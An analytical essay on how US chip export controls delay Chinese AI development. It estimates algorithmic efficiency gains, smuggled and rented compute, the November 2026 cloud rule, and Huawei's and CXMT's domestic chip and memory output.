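In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in the text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and six years of improvement in the recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. One H100 running at its rated speed could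 finish a run of that size in under three hours.

So a developer with very little compute gained 1.9-fold a year in compute efficiency from public sources alone, almost as much as *On the Origin* finds at the 2023 frontier. At this rate, a tenfold shortfall in compute would last 44 months. The actual delay is probably shorter, because the experiment leaves out post-training and the tests were easy. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, which would partly offset small developers' disadvantage with architectures.

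Scale dependence is a much weaker objection to Scher's estimate. Scher tracks the models that reached a given score with the least compute, so the result already includes any disadvantage from training at a smaller scale. In the *Price of Progress* data, the price of running a model fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so a capability that has just appeared at the frontier may get cheaper much faster than an old one. If training compute follows the same pattern, the long delays computed from small models don't apply to a newly dangerous capability.

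### Does a shortage of chips slow the search for better methods?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow research in rival states. Barnett bases this on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, having worked out from the original papers how much compute the inventors used. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. About half could also have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although testing them could still take many chips.

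The requirements are rising. Excluding those nine, the operations behind an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. The hardware that a fixed budget can buy improves more slowly than that, so researchers have been spending more. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, which would exclude most universities and many companies but not a large state's best-equipped laboratory.

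The design has several limits, most of which Barnett acknowledges. Papers report the experiments that worked, and the failures that came before them may have used far more compute. A first paper often shows that an idea works in a small model and leaves others to show that it works in a big one. The list also leaves out post-training and anything companies kept secret. But it may overstate the compute needed, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably have found ways to run smaller experiments.

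The transformer shows how much the second limit matters. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design, so their work fell well within the cap. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers without large clusters may fail to recognise scale-dependent methods like this one, or discard them because they do worse in small tests.

A state under chip controls will usually have enough chips for any single experiment, but it can't run as many at once. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a tenth of the compute, an actor would progress at 35 per cent of its former speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* implies a similar figure, one third, but both figures come from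 assumed formulas. If the actor had to find every improvement itself, its *g* would fall from 10 to about 2.3, and a tenfold compute shortfall would last 34 months instead of 12.

No actor is that isolated. Barnett's list suggests that a controlled developer takes most of its innovations from others. Of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself and took the other twelve from elsewhere. Five is probably an overcount, since companies tend to cite their own work. So *g* depends mostly on how much of the leaders' progress the denied actor can still learn about.

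### OpenAI's falling loss and the methods nobody publishes

In November 2026 OpenAI released evidence that its pretraining had improved sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits a trend to 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

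Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so *g* has not necessarily risen sevenfold. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump fits what was already public about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to much larger training runs. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together, which gives a rate about two and a half times the old one. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but the data don't show how much of it came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.

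Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

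If part of the acceleration does come from better methods, though, some of those methods will spread through distillation and staff who change employers, even though OpenAI published its results without explaining how it got them. Pachocki admitted that even the results give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and knowing that something is possible encourages others to look for it. Private data probably spread more slowly, because a rival that works out the general idea still has to build its own collection. Ho's review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

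Secrecy lengthens the lag whether or not there are chip controls. It also lengthens the delay, because an actor needs compute to rediscover methods for itself. Suppose the frontier *g* is 10 and half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, reaches the denied actor without any work on its part. If it has to find the other half itself at 35 per cent of normal speed, its *g* is about 4.8. A tenfold shortfall then causes a delay of 18 months instead of 12 for an actor that would otherwise have kept up with the frontier.

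That extra time is less secure than the rest because it lasts only while the method stays secret. If a method that cuts the required compute tenfold leaks, an actor with a tenfold shortfall can start its training run immediately.

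## How much compute can the denied side still get?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, adds up the chips from every channel and estimates that Chinese developers can still use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article with the same title, Corvino started from the compute needed to train and run China's models and got nearly the same number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and higher estimate for smuggling.

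| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases, 2020–2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 450,000 | 190,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Made in China | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

About two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total is foreign-made, and more than half of that is rented.

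### Chips bought before each rule

Chinese customers bought most of their legal stock after the controls began. ChinaTalk estimates that they had bought about 63,000 H100-equivalents by October 2022, when the first rule on AI chips took effect. They bought the other 400,000 afterwards, because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just within the rules.

Nvidia first sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. China bought 155,000 H100-equivalents of these before BIS banned both models in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which also had a lower arithmetic speed, and sold China about 1.5 million from February 2024 until the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. Those H20s provided only 224,000 H100-equivalents, and a similar AMD chip added about 20,000.

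Each new rule left buyers with everything they had bought under the old one. If a control arrives a year after the chip it targets, buyers already have a much larger stock of chips, which the control has to outlast.

### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against remote access by unapproved users. The rule also caps exports at half the volume shipped to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimated that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million chips. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so full use of the allowance would have increased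 the compute inside China by about half.

Actual deliveries have been far smaller. The US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

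Kress also gave a sales figure of $2.4 billion. If all of that was for H200s at the $27,000 apiece that IFP reports, Nvidia sold about 90,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) estimates that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Those would have cost about $16 billion at that price, so the estimate is hard to believe unless Nvidia had yet to record most of the sales.

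The Chinese government is responsible for some of this shortfall. Nvidia paused H200 production in March while it waited for China to approve imports, and Epoch AI notes that China restricted H20 imports after the US allowed sales again in July 2025. Chips that the US would license but China rejects add to China's lag, but US controls don't cause that part of it.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two independent ways. The first starts with the about 280,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Two cases account for nine-tenths of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres seemed to hold. Epoch discounted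 these figures because most of the allegations are unproven, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that the authorities and the press had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the total.

The second method estimates black-market sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal, by multiplying the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

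Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024, which both later studies built on, ranges from 20,000 to 800,000, with a central figure of 140,000. A single case can also change an estimate, as when ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment became public. Even Epoch's lower bound is well over half of what China bought legally, so forecasts that assume perfect enforcement, as Scharre's did, will overstate the delay.

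Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch reports that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A company that can find as many chips as it can pay for therefore gets half to two-thirds as much compute for the same money. At *g* = 10, this shortfall delays the company by two to four months.

### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks most prefer countries where American intelligence agencies have less access.

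Cloud rental is the least certain of the channels. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount China rents to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks it is closer to the truth. The upper figure is all the compute left for rent worldwide after subtracting what the leading American laboratories use.

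Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel to and from China, but the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and data. Carnegie's evidence on Alibaba and ByteDance also contradicts ChinaTalk's view. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to training there.

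The BIS (2026) rule of 19 November was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits on physical shipments in this way. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre can supply Chinese companies with at most 12 million units of "total processing performance" without a licence. This BIS measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a unit count as one. Data centres already above the limit risk losing future shipments if they don't get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

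A company could stay within the rule by renting 700 chips in each of many unconnected data centres. That would work reasonably well for answering users' questions, since each conversation needs only a few chips, but a large training run needs its chips connected. The rule therefore restricts training models more than running them. It also depends on the exporter knowing who the final customer is, which a front company can hide.

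### What Moonshot expects

The rule would probably slow Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing access, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

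A six-month delay to the next model would be consistent with the formula. If *g* is 10, a delay that long requires a 3.2-fold cut in compute, so Moonshot would have to lose about two-thirds of what it uses. If *g* is 3, losing about two-fifths would be enough. Rented chips make up 36 per cent of the national total, and a leading developer could easily depend on them more than the average company does.

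But the formula does not explain why the interval would stay at a year. A single cut in compute delays every later model by the same amount, so releases would be six months apart again after the first late one. If the interval stays doubled, the second model comes a year late and the third eighteen months late. That could happen if Moonshot also became unable to keep renting more chips each year, which would slow the growth of its compute.

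The report describes what people at one company expect in the worst case. Moonshot may find other chips. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official has already accused the company of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia hardware, and that Nvidia's chief disputed this. A developer can also release smaller improvements on schedule. Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.5 is late, but the company released an upgrade of an existing model in November instead.

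Z.ai's case also shows how easily a lag can be mistaken for a delay caused by chip controls. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source told The Business Times that the slip was partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and that Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year. The new computing restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and only that further slip would be a delay caused by chip controls.

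The rental market had started to react by late November. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent in under a month, and Asian data centres were asking American companies to take the place of Chinese customers.

### How large is the shortfall?

The shortfall also depends on how many chips China would have had without controls, which we can roughly guess from its earlier share of the market. Epoch AI estimates that China accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the same share would be about 4 million.

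China has 2.8 million, including its own chips. If, without controls, it would have bought the 4 million and made none of its own, the shortfall is a factor of 1.4. If it would have bought the 4 million and still made as many of its own as it has now, the shortfall is a factor of 1.7. The delay is two to three months at *g* = 10 and four to six months at *g* = 3.

Losing all the rented chips would raise the shortfall to between 2.2 and 2.7, and the delay would then be four to five months at *g* = 10 and nine to eleven months at *g* = 3. The November rule could therefore roughly double the delay if it works completely and Chinese companies find no substitute.

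These numbers are low, and there are reasons to think the true ones are higher. Chinese companies might have bought more than a fifth as the AI boom went on, although American companies' spending grew so fast that China's share might also have fallen. A national average also doesn't show the effect on frontier developers, who need the newest chips most. And the shortfall is probably growing. King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5 per cent as much compute as the United States. But if the true total is near the top of ChinaTalk's range, there was hardly any shortfall at the end of 2025.

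### How a stock of chips ages

A developer cut off from new chips still has its old ones, and they stay useful for longer than the pace of new products suggests. IFP reports that cloud companies' six-year-old Nvidia chips were sold out in early 2026 and that Google's eight-year-old chips were in full use. The price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 at the end of 2025, when a newer generation was already on sale.

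Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. An H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1.25 kilowatts, which comes to 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An A100 needs about 1.8 times as much energy for the same work, and Huawei's chips are similar to the A100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Owners usually retire old chips because newer ones would earn more from the same building and power supply, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer that can't buy newer ones.

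Breakdowns matter more. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its total, and it points out that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips. Old chips may also lack features that newer methods rely on. For instance, the A100 cannot do arithmetic directly in the 8-bit floating-point format that some recent developers use to save compute.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100-equivalents and can never get more, and a tenth of them fail each year. Training a model with the capability it wants currently takes 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months, the same as training a frontier model. IFP estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year.

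| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips still working | 20,000 | 18,000 | 16,200 |
| Needed for the fixed capability, *g* = 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed for the fixed capability, *g* = 3 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| Needed for a frontier model | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 |

The developer has enough chips after about nine months if *g* is 10, and after 19 months if *g* is 3. Breakdowns account for only about one month of the wait in each case. After two years at *g* = 10, the developer could train 16 such models at once.

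The stock becomes more useful for the fixed capability every year unless chips fail faster than the requirement falls. At *g* = 10, that would mean losing nine out of ten chips each year. For a frontier model, the same stock goes from a fifth of what is needed to less than a hundredth. Cutting off new chips can therefore do lasting damage to a rival's position at the frontier while delaying a particular dangerous capability by a year or so.

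### One project and a whole country

No single project has close to the national total of 2.8 million chips. The Horinger data centre holds about 3 per cent of it. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 36,000 Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 90,000 H100-equivalents, also equal to about 3 per cent of the national total.

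The American companies have far more compute. IFP equates two million H200s with the compute of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. The chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which would fall slightly short of that even if Beijing could put all of them into a single project. Google's own chips alone come to almost 4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

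Smuggled chips are particularly hard to pool. In 2024, dealers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and an order for 2,000 was unusual. These chips are now spread among many owners. The large diversions of 2025 may have gone to fewer customers, but nobody has published a list of them.

The count also depends on what the chips are used for. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which is what training mostly needs. Running a finished model depends more on how fast memory can supply data, and the H20 is unusually good at that. ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal purchases would come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 460,000. The controls have therefore restricted China's ability to train new models much more than its ability to run them for users.

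Corvino found that training was the largest category of demand for compute in China, and that casual users "barely register" even though there are hundreds of millions of them. A government that shut down chatbots to speed up one training project would therefore free fewer chips than the chatbots' popularity suggests.

### Small groups

A criminal or terrorist group needs so few chips that none of these totals matters. Epoch's list of smuggling cases includes a college student with six A100s and a merchant in Shenzhen with sixty. In October 2026 a university bought two H200s for 437,350 yuan (over $60,000) each, according to EconoTimes. That is more than twice the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly charged large Chinese buyers. A group that needs eight chips could tolerate the higher price, though it would be a serious problem for a buyer that needs 50,000.

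A group outside the embargoed countries can rent chips. At $4 per chip-hour, eight H200s cost about $23,000 for a month, and 64 cost about $560,000 for three months. Those 64 chips are about three in every million of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if all sales stopped, the group could still rent from the chips already installed.

The November rule also allows a lot of compute. A cluster just below its limit of 760 H100s, running at 40 per cent of rated speed for three months, could do the computation needed to train GPT-3 about seven times. The limit also applies only to companies headquartered in, or owned from, embargoed countries or Macau.

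## How soon can domestic chips fill the gap?

Chips made in China provide about a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use. The United States cannot block their sale, though it can restrict the machines and parts used to make them. The faster China's chip production grows, the sooner it makes up for the foreign chips that China cannot buy.

### What an AI chip needs

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and a densely wired base called an interposer connects the two. Factories print the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the most advanced machines, and the United States and its allies restrict their sale to China.

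Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The Chinese company SMIC makes most of the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips, and CXMT is China's largest memory maker. SMIC lacks the best lithography machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

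Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips have larger dies. If a wafer has an average of *D* randomly placed defects per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* with no defect is e^(−*DA*). In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets 70 per cent good dies when it makes a phone chip of 137 mm² would get only 12 per cent at 800 mm². Huawei has probably moved to smaller dies for this reason. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while those of the 2026 Ascend 950 are about 400 mm². At the defect density in the example, this change would raise the share of good dies from 18 to 35 per cent. But the 950 has only about half the rated speed of an H100, compared with three-quarters for the 910C.

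The bottleneck in Chinese chip production has changed. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei made up for weak domestic manufacturing with foreign parts. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, it got 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, partly by ordering through a front company. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted it. That stockpile should run out in 2026, and Chinese factories make too little HBM to replace it, so memory is now the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects that by 2028, the low performance of each chip will hold Huawei back almost as much as the memory shortage. Making much better chips would then require better lithography or a way to do without it, and Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

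Packaging is a smaller problem because China has assembled chips for foreign companies for decades. Huawei plans to use that experience to stack one logic die on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies.

### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

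The most detailed public forecast is Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap, which Somala and Bye (2026) summarised in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* The study estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches it to the chips that can use it, and divides by the amount each chip needs. This gives 1.5 million chips for 2026. The table's last column converts the chip counts using the chips' rated speeds.

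| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Mostly stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Chips with Chinese HBM account for only about a seventh of Huawei's compute. The figure for smuggled memory is speculative because the study infers it from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

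For later years, the study estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 per cent by 2028. XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, supplies a little more. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

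The reasons for the gap change between the two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

CXMT's expansion shrinks the first advantage, but the second grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei aims for its 970 chip, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon in each package. Even if Huawei meets its target, the 970 would only roughly match the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

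The 1 per cent figure somewhat understates what China can do alone, because it excludes chips that work without HBM. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, China can already make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 using only Chinese memory, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. The 950PR moves data to and from memory only about as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, so it suits some work much better than other work.

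The study also includes an optimistic case for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go into HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

### Is Chinese memory output higher than that?

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimated in February that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. That is five times the 120,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM.

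Timing probably explains most of the difference. CXMT's capacity grows sixfold during 2026, so a count based on its year-end rate is far higher than one based on wafers started early enough to become chips that year. Epoch AI notes that its allowances for this cut its 2026 figure fourfold. Without those allowances, and with the HBM that goes to other Chinese companies added back, Epoch AI's figure would also be about 600,000. The match is partly luck, since the two estimates assume different chips, but the estimates seem to differ more on when the memory arrives than on how much CXMT can eventually make.

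Recent news supports the later date. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT would start making HBM3E, a more advanced type, although as few as 20 per cent of the chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, and Huawei had not named the maker of the HBM in the chips it was shipping. If that is right, even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips for 2026 may be too high.

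Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before, though. In late 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips that year. The assumption was deliberately aggressive, at double the highest public estimates McGuire had found. Epoch AI's best estimate is now 800,000, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000. Much of that output depended on foreign dies and memory. McGuire's aggressive case assumes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but Huawei's compute output still falls to 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

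### Ascend chips in use

Huawei's Horinger data centre is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that its three operating buildings hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on each roof, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could draw. They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened, which gives a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

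That is about 7 per cent of the compute in Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise Horinger's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December, and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

Horinger is better evidence of what Huawei could do with foreign parts than of what China can make alone. Nearly all its chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The building due in 2028 will use Ascend 950s, so whether it opens on time will be better evidence of what SMIC and CXMT can make.

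The Chinese developer DeepSeek already serves customers with the 950. On 1 December it released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on these chips and said they handle substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median user waited 0.28 seconds for a reply to begin and then received about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Those speeds are good, but DeepSeek chose the sample, and the system had already processed and stored most of the input text.

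Training on Ascend chips is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Other companies have reported more success. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), the Chinese company iFLYTEK said in January 2024 that it had trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

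Ascend chips can help with training even if developers never train on them. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Each Ascend chip that takes over serving users leaves more Nvidia compute for training new models.

### Why 1 per cent of Nvidia's output may be enough

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is a good measure of whether China can keep up with the frontier, but reaching a fixed capability depends on the absolute amount of compute.

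Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, one of the most capable models of mid-2024. The table shows how many training runs of that size different groups of Ascend chips could complete in three months, at 30 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Llama-sized runs in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 5 |
| Made in 2026 with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 7 |
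| All Ascend chips made in 2026 | 880,000 | 53 |
| Made in 2028 with Chinese HBM | 1 million | 61 |

Horinger alone could finish one in about 18 days. If Huawei's software were so poor that the chips ran at 10 per cent of their rated speed, it would take less than two months.

A newly dangerous capability would probably need far more compute than Llama did. Suppose it first appears at the end of 2026, in a model that took all of Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, three months to train. Two years later, the same capability would need about 126,000 H100-equivalents if *g* is 3, or about 11,000 if *g* is 10. These are, respectively, an eighth and about 1 per cent of what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese HBM. If Ascend chips did only half as much useful work as their ratings suggest, the shares would double to a quarter and 2 per cent. So one well-supplied project could probably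 reach the capability within about two years, even if China could not get another foreign chip or memory stack and Nvidia made a hundred times as much compute as Huawei in 2028.

Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that China's supply of Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, but they doubted that this was enough to create leading models. Dozens of developers share the chips, much of the compute goes to running models, and large Huawei clusters have used their chips inefficiently. A government could solve the first two problems for one urgent project by reassigning chips, but solving the third would require better engineering.

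### Why equipment controls take longer to work

A ban on chip sales starts to reduce a country's compute within half a year, if chips go into use in a data centre four months after they are sold, as Cottier and Bye assume. The shortfall then grows over the next year or two, as the chips the country would have bought keep improving.

Selling chips to China can quickly undo the delay that export controls create. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia had exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would have gained more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

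Factories can keep producing chips for years with equipment they acquired before a ban. According to an analysis cited in AI Frontiers, CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The US restricted that equipment in December 2024, so the restriction may take two or three years to limit CXMT's output. SMIC also kept expanding after the controls began, because it could still buy many foreign tools.

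The effect of equipment controls builds up over time. Suppose a country's chip output would double every year if it could buy any machine it wanted, but grows by only 30 per cent a year under controls. After one year it makes 65 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have made, and after four years only 18 per cent. Equipment controls also determine how long a chip ban keeps working, because a country with good enough machines can eventually make the chips it cannot buy. But if the delay for a dangerous capability is only a year or two, equipment restrictions must already have been in place for several years when the capability appears, because starting them then is too late.

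### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that this has sped up the Chinese chipmaking the controls were meant to slow. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who can no longer rely on American suppliers, while American companies lose revenue they would have spent on research. ITIF's main example is Huawei, which used TSMC to make its first Ascend chip in 2019, moved production to mainland China after US restrictions, and was making an improved version there by 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 per cent before the controls to 50 per cent.

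Epoch AI's study supports part of this argument. Nvidia's software is better than Huawei's partly because leading AI companies constantly give Nvidia feedback on its weaknesses. Chip controls push more Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei gets more of this feedback too. DeepSeek's new code is an example, since other companies can now use it to run their models on Ascend.

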